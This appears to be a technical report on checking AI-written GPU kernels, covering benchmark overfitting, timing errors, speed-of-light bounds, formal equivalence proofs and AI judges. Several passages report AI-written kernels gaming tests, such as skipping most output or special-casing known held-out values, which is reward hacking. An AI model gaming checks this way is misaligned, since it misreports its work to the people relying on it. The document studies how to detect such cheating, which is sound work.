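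They also attacked four language model benchmarks by making thousands of submissions that chose randomly between two models for each question, then combining the choices that had scored well into a final submission. When the leaderboard released scores by task for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the final submission ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 percent of trials. When the leaderboard released only new overall records, this happened in 49 percent of trials. Kernel benchmarks that report a separate speed for each configuration give similarly detailed feedback, so a tester who wants to reuse a sample should report as little as possible.

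**Hidden inputs that nobody can list in advance** protect against programs that recognize particular values. Keeping a value secret is not enough if it comes from a short public list. In the experiment without hints, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for one held-out setting because that setting is a standard value in cryptography. No harm resulted, since GPT-5.5 optimized the other settings equally well. If the tester picks a size from 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with special code for 128 of them will almost never be tested on one of those 128.

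Gallego proves that special code of this kind can inflate the average score by at most 2σL√(μ/N), where L is the number of values the kernel singles out, σ is the most the special code can change the score, and μ is the probability of the most likely value. With L = 128, N = 2,048 and μ = 1/100,000, the limit is about 0.018σ. A simulated search that could recognize every possible value gained about 0.14σ, roughly eight times as much.

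This theorem doesn't apply to a kernel that treats all sizes below 1,000 differently, because a single condition then covers many values. It also doesn't apply to a method that works well only on evenly spread data. A large enough fresh sample from the distribution that matters exposes both problems. Gallego's single held-out configuration revealed 16 failures, but it certifies very little about the 37 kernels that passed. By the rule for testing a program, one clean test gives 95 percent confidence only that a kernel fails on no more than 95 percent of configurations. Reducing that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 held-out configurations for each kernel.

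## Measuring speed claims

A kernel that passes every correctness test may still be no faster than the program it replaces. Speed needs separate evidence because it is a quantity, not a yes-or-no property of an output. A kernel's running time varies slightly between runs, even on the same input, and also depends on the GPU, the input size and what else the machine is doing.

### Sources of timing error

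A program that launches a GPU kernel normally continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer stopped at that point measures only the launch. If the program waits, the timer also counts the delay before the program wakes up. Korolev (2026) measured this delay at about 130 microseconds in *What Irregularity Costs*, which compares programming languages on one GPU task. The delay affected the languages unevenly and made one language's slowest runs look four times as long, although the kernel's own time was steady. Korolev fixed this by timing several launches together and dividing the total by their number. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench benchmark now records when each kernel starts and ends on the GPU, according to doubleAI.

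Caches cause a different error. A GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory, so a test that repeats the same input may run faster than it would for a real user, whose data has to come from slower memory. The first few runs are often too slow because they include one-time setup. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues discard 10 warm-up runs, then time 50 runs in each of three trials. Before each timed run, they overwrite 256 megabytes of memory to clear the cache.

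GPUs also change their clock speed with temperature and power use. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports typical variation of 5 to 15 percent between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. Korolev saw a GPU's clock rise from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz in one session, enough to make a program tested late look up to 1.8 times as fast as one tested early. Alternating between the programs spreads this effect over both. Clock changes can also hide a real speedup. Agarwal and colleagues retracted one because their timing loop left the GPU idle between runs, which slowed the clock.

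Testers can lock the clock at a speed the GPU can sustain, but this can change which kernel is faster. Suppose one kernel needs 1 millisecond of arithmetic and another spends 1.2 milliseconds waiting for memory. At half the clock speed, the first takes 2 milliseconds, while the second still takes about 1.2. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that a standard profiler's default lock made kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower than in production, and that no simple rule converted the profiler's utilization percentages to production speeds.

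Other jobs on the same GPU can cause larger errors. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that running eight test jobs per GPU made kernels appear to take 1.5 to 3.2 times as long. In one search, the best kernel took 49.0 microseconds when it ran alone and its closest rival took 50.3. With 64 agents sharing GPUs, the measurements were 53.9 and 49.3, so the search would have kept the slower kernel. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove this error, because interference tends to add time. Reserving a GPU for an agent's whole session does remove it, but the GPU was idle for 96.6 percent of the session profiled in the paper. The paper's system therefore reserves the GPU only for the timed part of each test.

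Repeated runs can also agree with one another and still be wrong. One of Korolev's tests gave 0.047 milliseconds in one pass and 0.060 in each of three later passes, and nothing within the first pass looked unusual. A thousand runs in one session may therefore provide little more information than one independent measurement.

Searching for the fastest kernel makes timing errors worse because it favors kernels whose errors make them look fast. If a search times 100 equally fast kernels with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 percent, the apparent winner will look about 7.5 percent faster than it is. Timing the winner again corrects for this. When Agarwal and colleagues did so, three claimed speedups disappeared and 22 held up.

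### How the average changes the verdict

Averaging speed ratios can make each of two kernels look faster than the other. Suppose a new kernel is twice as fast as the old one on one input and half as fast on another. Its mean speedup is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, or 25 percent. The old kernel's speedups over the new one are 0.5 and 2, so its mean speedup is also 25 percent.

The geometric mean avoids this contradiction by averaging the logarithms of the speedups. The mean of ln 2 and ln 0.5 is 0, so the geometric mean is e⁰ = 1, or no gain.

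Neither average measures how long a user will wait. If the old kernel takes 10 milliseconds on each input, the new one takes 5 and 20, so the total rises from 20 to 25. If the old kernel takes 100 milliseconds on the first input and 10 on the second, the new one takes 50 and 20, so the total falls from 110 to 70. Someone who knows the workload should compare total times. The geometric mean makes more sense for a library whose users have very different workloads.

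However, if a wrong kernel counts as a speedup of zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so a single failure makes the average log speedup minus infinity. A shifted log score uses ln(1 + s) for a speedup of s, so a failure contributes zero. A system that doubles the speed on nine tasks and fails on the tenth then averages 0.99, the same as a system with a speedup of 1.69 on every task. The shift brings back some of the earlier bias, since the kernel that is twice as fast on one input and half as fast on the other now scores the same as a uniform speedup of 1.12.

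Leaving failures out of an average speedup makes a system that fails often look better than it is. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) reviewed another developer's kernels for 59 tasks and accepted a kernel for 52 of them. The geometric mean speedup of 1.13 covers only those 52, so they also plot the share of tasks that reach each level of speedup, with failures counted as zero.

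A single average also doesn't show how much the speedup varies between problems. Cursor reported a geometric mean speedup of 1.38 on SOL-ExecBench, but its system more than doubled the speed on 19 percent of the problems and failed to beat the baseline on many others. Comparing Cursor's 1.38 with doubleAI's average of 2.24 for WarpSpeed is fair only if the latter is also a geometric mean.

A reported speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the type of average. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, PyTorch took 0.182 milliseconds for a table lookup in its ordinary mode and 0.044 milliseconds after its compiler had optimized the code. A kernel that takes 0.09 milliseconds is about twice as fast as ordinary PyTorch but only about half as fast as the compiled version. Agarwal and colleagues count a speedup only against the fastest of three baselines.

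### A lower bound instead of a best possible kernel

A speedup over an old program doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, and nobody has the best possible kernel to compare with. SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, instead uses an estimate of the shortest time the hardware would allow. Lin and colleagues call it the speed-of-light (SOL) bound:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

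The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. The calculation requires about 137 billion operations, which take 0.14 milliseconds at a peak of 990 trillion per second. Moving the matrices takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the bound is 0.14 milliseconds.

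The SOL Score places a kernel's time T_k on a scale set by this bound and a baseline time T_b:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1.0 if it reaches the bound. With a bound of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 200 scores 0.25. A kernel with wrong outputs scores zero.

The benchmark's 235 problems come from 124 AI models, and most have about 16 input sizes. NVIDIA's agents wrote kernels with a median score of 0.732 when the original PyTorch programs were the baseline. Under the formula, that score means closing about 63 percent of the gap between PyTorch and the bound. These kernels then became the new baseline, so a kernel that matches them now scores 0.5. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable.

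A kernel's speedup over PyTorch was a poor guide to how much faster it could still get. Across the benchmark, speedup had almost no correlation with distance from the bound (r = 0.10). Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the bound.

### What the bound catches and what it misses

The bound can expose an impossible speed claim even if no one checks the output. For example, the KernelBench softmax task requires reading 1.6 billion numbers and writing as many. In 16-bit format that is 6.4 gigabytes, which takes at least 3.2 milliseconds on an A100 GPU that moves about 2 terabytes per second. A kernel that finishes much sooner, like the one that wrote only 0.3 percent of its output, cannot have read and written all the numbers.

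Hari and colleagues flag any kernel whose runtime is more than 10 percent below the bound. This check rarely flagged anything, because most kernels that cheated were still too slow to beat the bound. An AI reviewer caught many more by reading the code alongside the description of the expected work that comes with the bound. Without any of these checks, one of their agents would have had an average speedup of 5.34 instead of 2.85.

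A kernel can beat the bound and still be correct, because the bound counts the operations in a particular method. One KernelBench task multiplies matrices, keeps the largest number in each row, subtracts that number's average (which is the number itself) and applies a function that leaves zero unchanged. The answer is always zero, so a kernel that only writes zeros is correct. Hari and colleagues dropped the task. A less artificial example is Strassen's method, which, used once, replaces eight half-size matrix multiplications with seven and could bring the arithmetic time up to 12.5 percent below the usual bound.

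A bound can also be too high if it assumes 32-bit arithmetic when the task permits 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster. Legitimate kernels would then look suspicious, so Hari and colleagues use a 16-bit bound to check for cheating.

A bound that is too low exaggerates the room for improvement and lets more cheating go undetected. The simplest version assumes that the GPU reads each number from main memory only once, but large tasks don't fit in the cache, so the GPU must read some numbers again. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that calculates these bounds. On KernelBench's single-operation tasks, the simple bound suggested that PyTorch could become 4.3 times as fast on average. Allowing for the limited cache reduced this to 1.9 times. A kernel that skipped half the work could therefore still take longer than the simple bound and escape detection.

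In SOLAR, a language model translates the original program into a simpler form, and ordinary code calculates the bound from the translation. SOLAR compares the two programs' outputs on sample inputs, so a wrong translation can pass if the samples don't expose the error. Huang and colleagues observed no program that ran faster than its bound. This is evidence that the bounds are not too high, but it doesn't show that any kernel could reach them, since no program could run faster than a bound of zero either.

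### How much of a real program gets faster

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a program that uses it. If that part takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by p(1 − 1/s). Agarwal and colleagues measured p for seven workloads in September 2026. They counted operations that AI-written kernels could plausibly improve and excluded library routines that they considered already optimal:

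| Workload | Share that new kernels could improve | Projected saving in total time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B language model, in use | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| Qwen 14B language model, training | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| Qwen 14B language model, in use | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| DLRM recommender, training | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| ResNet-50 image model, in use | 46.1% | – |
| ResNet-50 image model, training | 55.3% | – |
| DLRM recommender, in use | 58.2% | 8.63% |

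Even if the improved operations took no time, the Llama model would run only 1.1 times as fast, and the recommender 2.4 times as fast. Language models gain least because they spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and attention, which engineers have already optimized heavily. The recommender spends much of its time on table lookups, which AI-written kernels sped up more.

The projections for language models are probably too high. They all multiply the share by about 0.148, a factor that matches the results on 12 recommender tasks, where the AI system beat the baseline on five with a median speedup of 1.552. Using the paper's KernelBench figures instead (a 37 percent success rate and a median speedup of 1.235), the three language model workloads would save only 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

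The shares could be too low for newer hardware and number formats. doubleAI reports a 4-bit attention kernel that is 14.9 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline, so not every attention routine is close to optimal. Agarwal and colleagues also used only one type of GPU, with one batch size and input shape per profile. A saving of 1 percent can still be worth a lot to a company that runs thousands of GPUs, but it is far less than a reader might expect from a benchmark speedup of 2 or 3 times.

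### What a speed certificate would say

A PAC-style claim about speed has to specify the input distribution, the hardware and its settings, the baseline, the statistic and the confidence. An example is "On an H100 locked at 1,500 megahertz with no other jobs running, the new kernel is at least 5 percent faster than compiled PyTorch on 99 percent of inputs from this distribution, with 95 percent confidence."

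This turns speed back into a yes-or-no property, so the rule for testing a program applies. After the search ends, the tester draws 300 new inputs, times both programs on each, and issues the certificate only if the new kernel is at least 5 percent faster on all of them. If the tester only needs to claim that the kernel is this much faster on 90 percent of inputs, 30 tests are enough. Even with a certificate, the kernel could be much slower on the remaining inputs, which may be unacceptable if someone is waiting for each answer.

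A claim about the average needs more data. Suppose every speedup lies between one eighth and eight. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,600 inputs are then enough to estimate the geometric mean to within about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Without limits on the speedups, the inequality gives no guarantee, because a few rare inputs could change the average substantially.

As with a validator's mistakes, more tests can make up for random timing errors, but not for a clock change or background job that makes the new kernel look faster throughout. If the claim covers more than one machine, the test also has to sample machines. Timing 300 inputs on one H100 samples 300 inputs but only one GPU.

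## Machine-checked proofs of optimized code

A proof can establish that a program does not fail on any input the specification covers, whereas tests on a sample of inputs can only bound how often it fails. The proof's guarantee therefore has no ε and no δ. A computer checks every step, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Like an interactive proof with no soundness error, this also protects against an AI system that keeps revising its work until something passes, because a false statement has no valid proof.

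For GPU kernels, the usual aim is to prove equivalence, meaning that a fast kernel computes the same function as a simpler reference. The reference serves as the specification.

### Comparing two kernels as formulas

Volta, a tool first described in November 2025, runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers and compares the resulting formulas. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, illustrate it with softmax. For two inputs x and y, the first output of the reference is

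e^x / (e^x + e^y).

A faster version goes through the inputs once, keeps track of the largest so far, M, and rescales its running total whenever M rises. Its first output is

e^(x−M) / (e^(x−M) + e^(y−M)).

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by e^M gives the reference formula, so the two kernels are equivalent. The faulty softmax kernel that returns only zeros passes KernelBench's test on every input, but it would fail this equivalence check because zero is not equivalent to the reference formula.

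The threads of a kernel can run in too many orders to try them all. Volta runs each thread in turn until it reaches a barrier, and records which memory locations the thread reads and writes. If two threads use the same location with no barrier between them, and at least one writes to it, the kernel has a data race and Volta rejects it. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if a kernel has no races or deadlocks (threads waiting for one another forever), every order produces the same formulas, so running one order is enough.

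Volta then checks whether two formulas that look different are equal. It subtracts one from the other, clears the fractions, moves any constant in an exponent into the coefficient, and writes the result as a sum of terms p·e^h, where p and h are polynomials and no two terms have the same h. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With one variable, this is because one exponential outgrows all the others as x increases. If the sum is zero everywhere, dividing it by that exponential makes the other terms shrink to zero, so the polynomial multiplying that exponential must also shrink to zero, which only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. For example, e^x·e^x − e^(2x) becomes (1 − 1)e^(2x), which is zero, but x·e^x − e^(2x) has the coefficients x and −1, so it can't be zero everywhere.

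Volta is sound and complete for a class of kernels that Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs. A CTA, or cooperative thread array, is a block of threads that work together. In a structured CTA, the number of threads, the array sizes, the branches and the memory addresses don't depend on the data. If Volta accepts two such kernels, they agree on all real-number inputs, and if it finds their formulas unequal, they differ on some input. Matrix multiplication and attention usually qualify. Sorting doesn't, because comparisons between data items determine what the program does next. The completeness proof also requires that the formulas be built only from addition, multiplication and exponentials of polynomials.

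In practice, Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. It could therefore miss a fault in a partly filled last block, and ordinary tests often miss such boundary faults too.

Driscoll and colleagues tried Volta on a well-known NVIDIA tutorial that gives seven increasingly fast versions of a program for adding numbers in parallel. Volta proved the first four equivalent and rejected the last three for data races. Those three relied on groups of 32 threads running in lockstep, which newer GPUs don't guarantee. Volta also verified a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds, and three matrix multiplication kernels by Claude Code. Comparing the formulas took less than three minutes for every kernel.

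### Proofs written by AI agents

Volta uses a fixed procedure, so it can only compare the kinds of formulas its designers planned for. In *LARK* (November 2026), AI agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. Ordinary code first translates the kernel into a Lean description of what each operation does to a model GPU. The proof then has three stages:

1. The system proves that the kernel has no data races. Most of these proofs are automatic, and an agent attempts the rest.
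2. An agent divides the kernel into segments, such as the body of a loop, and proves that the segmented version behaves exactly like the original.
3. Agents prove, segment by segment, that the kernel computes the same function as the PyTorch reference.

Segments let an agent prove a fact about a loop body once and extend it to every repetition by induction. A proof without segments took 29 percent more input tokens on one attention kernel, but fewer on two short kernels.

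The task fixes the statement to be proved before the agents start, so an agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't produce a false certificate. Fixing the right statement matters because a proof of the wrong one is useless. *LARK* cites audits of Lean benchmarks that found some theorems with missing conditions and others that were trivially true.

On 12 simple tasks, each a single operation, GLM 5.3 proved 10 kernels correct in NVIDIA's low-level language PTX, 10 in AMD's HIP and 9 in CUDA. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five harder kernels, which combine several operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one. Two smaller models proved only the three simplest kernels, which process each number separately. Agents failed because they ran out of attempts or money, so a missing proof is weak evidence of a bug. The system also rejected all 42 kernels in which its developers had planted a bug. No valid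 proof should exist for those kernels, so this mainly tested the translation and the model GPU.

*LARK* also reports proofs for nine of ten kernels from widely used open-source software for language models. The theorems are about versions of the kernels that the developers had to adapt first. In nine of the ten kernels, the changes affected the kernel's meaning, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

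The tenth kernel, a softmax from the project llm.c, has a previously unknown data race. In its last pass, a thread reads an output value that another thread may be overwriting. The kernel then discards the value, so the race never affects the output and comparing outputs could not reveal it. *LARK* requires every kernel to be free of races, so it rejected this one.

### Faults that depend on timing

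Many of the newest kernels copy data in the background while they calculate, and neither Volta nor *LARK* supports the asynchronous operations this requires. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does. The tool works out which operations the barriers force into a particular order, whatever the timing. It then checks that all conflicting memory accesses are ordered, and compares the kernel's formulas with those of a reference.

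Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 configurations (kernels with fixed input sizes and launch settings) from 12 GPU libraries and compilers.

| Outcome | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible fault in synchronization or memory use | 64 |
| Unsupported, because the data affect the control flow | 17 |
| Not proved equivalent to the reference | 2 |
| Ran out of time or memory | 1 |

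The median successful proof took 14.9 seconds. Both kernels in the "not proved equivalent" group gave wrong results on some permitted inputs. Developers confirmed and fixed several of the flagged faults, including some in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. But not all of the 64 flagged configurations produce wrong outputs. In one CUTLASS kernel, for example, the compiler adds the wait that the source code lacks.

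A kernel from the FlashMLA library shows why tests miss such faults. Some threads could reuse a memory buffer before others had finished reading it. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests, but 637 of them failed when Wu and colleagues added a delay before the last read.

If those tests had been random draws, the rule for testing a program would have limited the error rate to about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. That limit might have held for that GPU at its usual speed, but with the delay the error rate was 42 percent. Thread timing is also part of the test distribution, and choosing inputs at random does not randomize it. A proof that covers every possible execution order avoids this problem.

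Such proofs can also make kernels faster, because they show which barriers and waits are unnecessary. Wu and colleagues removed some of these from 83 of 95 kernels. The median reduction in running time was only 1 percent, but the largest was 15 percent.

### A data race that does no harm

Some programs contain data races on purpose, because coordinating threads takes time. One example is the kernel that doubleAI's WarpSpeed wrote for finding connected components, which are groups of vertices linked by edges.

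In the standard method, each vertex stores the number of a parent in the same component. Following the parents leads to a root, and vertices with the same root belong to the same component. To shorten later searches, a thread that has followed a path can make a vertex on it point directly to a higher ancestor. The threads do this without coordinating, so one may overwrite what another has just written.

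Suppose vertex 4 points to 3, 3 points to 2, and 2 points to the root, 1. One thread is about to change the parent of 4 to 2, and another is about to change it to 1. Whichever thread writes last, a search from 4 still ends at 1, though it may take an extra step.

This always works because every shortcut points from a vertex to one of its ancestors in the tree as it would be without shortcuts. When two trees merge, one root becomes the parent of the other, so vertices gain ancestors but never lose any. A shortcut therefore points to an ancestor even if the thread writing it read that ancestor's number some time ago. All pointers lead upward within the same component, so a search can't enter another component or go round in a circle. It ends at the correct root whatever the order of the writes.

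The argument covers only the shortcuts. Merging two trees requires an update that other threads can't interfere with. If one thread made root 5 point to 2 while another made it point to 3, the second write would erase the first, and the program might report one component as two. The argument also assumes that a thread reads either the old number or the new one, never a mixture. GPUs normally behave this way, but the CUDA language doesn't guarantee it when ordinary reads and writes race.

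Testing and routine review can both mislead here. This kernel would pass tests, but so did the FlashMLA kernel, whose race was harmful. A reviewer who treats every data race as a bug would catch the one in FlashMLA but would also flag this kernel, whose race is harmless. The argument about ancestors distinguishes the two cases.

Lean could check that argument if someone wrote it out formally, but none of the three tools could certify the kernel automatically. The kernel's memory addresses and the length of its searches depend on the graph, as they do in many other graph kernels. Current automatic provers therefore largely cannot verify the most prominent test case for PAC-style checking.

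### Rounding

Volta, *LARK* and SentryWard all treat numbers as exact, so the two softmax kernels that Volta proves equivalent can give different results on a real GPU. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, or e^88.7. If one input is 89, the reference kernel computes e^89, which overflows to infinity. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns an undefined value. The faster kernel subtracts the maximum input first and returns the right answer.

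Engineers can test for rounding errors separately, and *LARK* reports such a test, with its tolerance, beside each theorem. Proving a useful limit on the rounding error is harder. Driscoll and colleagues point out that when a kernel reorders additions, contrived inputs can make the worst-case error huge, so a limit that covers those inputs is a poor guide to the error in ordinary use.

Browne, Lee and Salvi took a stricter approach in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (October 2026), proving that kernels match their references as 32-bit floating-point programs. They used Lean to verify the calculation and VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, to rule out data races and invalid memory accesses. On 30 KernelBench problems, Claude Opus 5 produced kernels with a Lean proof for all 30 and with both proofs for 22. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18 and 11, respectively. The researchers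 ran each model only once, on problems their translator could handle.

This method catches differences that reasoning in exact arithmetic would miss. One kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, and tested whether each number was less than zero. Floating-point arithmetic has a negative zero, which is not less than zero, so the kernel left it unchanged, while the reference returns positive zero. A test with a tolerance treats the two zeros as equal. The difference seldom matters, but dividing 1 by negative zero gives minus infinity instead of plus infinity.

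The stricter standard also excludes many useful kernels. For example, it fixes the order of the additions in matrix multiplication, which fast kernels often change to gain speed. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels. Their proofs also treat the exponential as an unknown function, which is valid only if the kernel and PyTorch use the same routine for it. The Lean proof is about a sequential translation of the kernel, so users have to trust that translation.

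### Input sizes and specifications

A proof from Volta, *LARK* or SentryWard covers only one set of input sizes. For the softmax kernel with the padding bug, a proof for rows of 256 numbers would be valid but would not show whether the kernel works on rows of 3.

One could combine proof with sampling by drawing 300 sizes at random and proving the kernel correct for each. At 15 seconds per proof, this would take about 75 minutes. If every proof succeeded, the rule for testing a program would give 95 percent confidence that the kernel is correct, apart from rounding, for at least 99 percent of sizes. The ε would apply only to the sizes, because each proof covers all possible data of its size.

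None of these proofs establishes how fast a kernel is. *LARK* proves that a kernel finishes, but its speed still has to be measured.

The specification is a more fundamental limit. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, Lean will accept a proof that a program returning an empty list is correct. If the specification is an existing program, a program proved equivalent to it will have the same bugs. For example, a kernel proved equivalent to cuGraph's version of Leiden would also return disconnected communities. A specification can also leave out side effects. The theorems in *LARK* cover only the contents of the output array, so a certified kernel could still write to memory outside the areas assigned to it.

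Users also have to trust the description of the hardware. *LARK* compared its definition of each GPU operation with a real GPU on random inputs, so even these proofs depend partly on sampled tests. An agent wrote the Lean version of each PyTorch reference, and *LARK* also tested those versions.

### Cost and coverage

Checking can scale to very large proofs written with AI. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude, the company's AI. For code, finding a proof and stating the right theorem are harder than checking the proof.

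Proofs vary widely in how much time and money they take. SentryWard takes a median of 15 seconds, compared with five minutes for 300 one-second tests. With GLM 5.3, each simple kernel that *LARK* certified in PTX or CUDA cost about $73, including failed attempts. At that price, proofs for WarpSpeed's 576 sets of kernels would cost about $42,000 if each set were as easy as one simple kernel. A company selling a widely used library could afford that, so the main obstacle is that the tools don't support such kernels.

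Sampling works on far more programs than proof does, because it needs only a program that runs and a validator that can judge its outputs. It also tests the real hardware, including its rounding. Where a proof is available, it covers rare inputs and unusual timings that sampling can miss, and it doesn't rely on a tolerance that may hide wrong answers. Testers can then concentrate on rounding, speed and the input sizes that the proof doesn't cover.

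## Model judges and expert review of open-ended engineering work

Proofs need a specification and tests need a validator, but a lot of engineering work has neither. Suppose an AI system writes a plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system. The plan covers the order in which departments switch over, the backups, the staff training and what to do if the new system fails. No program can determine whether the plan is good, so the hospital has to rely on experts or other AI models to judge it.

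### Why the PAC argument does not carry over

A PAC guarantee limits how often a program is wrong, so each output has to be either right or wrong. One engineering plan is usually better than another in some respects and worse in others. Even mathematical proofs, which are either valid or not, vary in quality. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared AI-written solutions to 382 competition problems, considering only cases where both solutions were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average about 3.5 times as long as necessary, and most measures of quality had little relation to how often a model was right. Quality also depends on the reader, since an expert may prefer a compressed proof and a student a detailed one. The study therefore compared proofs in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. Such comparisons produce a ranking, but the top-ranked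 plan may still be too poor to use.

The hospital could ask an expert for a yes-or-no decision on whether to approve the plan. The rule for testing a program would then require 300 approvals in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that experts would reject at most 1 percent of such plans. But the hospital is moving its records only once, so it has only one plan to test. A company that writes these plans for many hospitals has many plans to test, if the hospitals are similar enough to count as draws from one distribution, but it would have to pay for 300 reviews. Schipper (2026) reports in *Eight reports, one bar* that the organisers of a competition for AI safety reports told judges to expect 20 to 30 minutes per report. At that speed, 300 reviews would take 100 to 150 hours, and a hospital's plan would take far more than half an hour to review.

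The specification also has to stay the same while the tester collects the sample, but people often discover what they want by reading a proposal. The hospital may not realise until it sees the timetable that its emergency department can't be without records for six hours, even at night. A plan that met every written requirement then becomes unacceptable, and earlier approvals of similar plans no longer count as successes.

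Reviewers' standards can also shift. Schipper wrote down criteria before judging eight reports in that competition, seven of them in one evening. A script that tracked the scores showed that the standard had still slipped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's account of eight reports, but it shows why 300 approvals may not all reflect the same standard.

### AI models as judges

An AI judge is much cheaper than an expert and doesn't get tired. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied when such a judge is useful, testing 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek series on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics, matrix multiplication and science questions. One model solved each problem, and another read the solution and judged it correct or incorrect. All the problems had reference answers, so the researchers could score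 the judges.

The accuracy of a judge is a poor measure of its value. If a solver is right on 90 percent of problems, a judge that accepts everything is also right 90 percent of the time, but it is useless. Lu and colleagues instead use verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82 percent are right, so the verifier gain is 22 percentage points. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero. When the researchers let solvers retry until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times, verifier gain predicted fairly well which pairs of models would improve most.

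Models gained least from judging their own answers, and models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from doing so. Judging answers from another model in the same family helped slightly more, and judging answers from an unrelated family helped most. This is because judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes, even when the models came from different families.

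Training models to reason sharpened this contrast. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 35 percentage points on average and made them better at judging unrelated models, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Part of the explanation may be that these models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors that a further check by the same model could catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

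Judges helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and least with factual questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues say this is because there is no shortcut for checking a product, but Freivalds' check is one, so the judges probably failed to use it.

Most of the hospital's plan resembles the knowledge questions, because a judge needs to know almost as much about hospitals and backups as the planner did to notice inadequate backup arrangements. This suggests that AI judges help less with those parts of the plan than with mathematics, although the models in the study had at most 72 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026.

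Even a decent judge can accept mostly bad work when the task is hard. Suppose a solver produces a good plan one time in ten, and the judge accepts every good plan and a fifth of the bad ones. Of 100 plans, it accepts 10 good ones and 18 bad ones, so 64 percent of the accepted plans are bad. If the solver retries until the judge accepts a plan, that plan will probably be bad.

AI judges also have biases unrelated to similar reasoning. Petrov and colleagues list preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing. A tester can find some of these biases without labels, using metamorphic tests like those for GPU kernels. Swapping the order of two plans should not change which one the judge prefers, and repeating a paragraph should not raise a plan's score. A judge can pass these tests and still be wrong, because they check only whether its judgments are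 consistent.

### When several judges agree

If one judge is unreliable, the hospital could ask several and trust the plan if they all approve. As with separately written versions of a program, this works well only if the judges make independent mistakes.

The classic evidence against independence is Knight and Leveson's experiment, which Butler and Finelli cited. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. On a million random inputs, six programs never failed and the worst failed on about 1 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They failed together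 on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Judges can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two judges never communicate, and each misjudges half of the difficult plans and 1 percent of the rest. If a tenth of plans are difficult, each judge's overall error rate is 5.9 percent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will misjudge about 0.35 percent of plans. The true figure is about 2.5 percent, roughly seven times as high, because nearly all the shared errors are on the difficult plans.

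Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions eight times. It gave the same answer every time on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. If errors were independent and occurred 20 percent of the time, all eight answers would be wrong on only about three questions in a million.

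Unanimous answers were still right more often, 91.5 percent of the time compared with about 62 percent for the other questions. But the researchers needed the answer key to find this out. Nobody can convert the number of judges who agree into an error rate without knowing how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, and measuring that requires cases with known answers. Expert labels can supply those answers, except where the experts make the same mistakes.

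### Testing a judge without any labels

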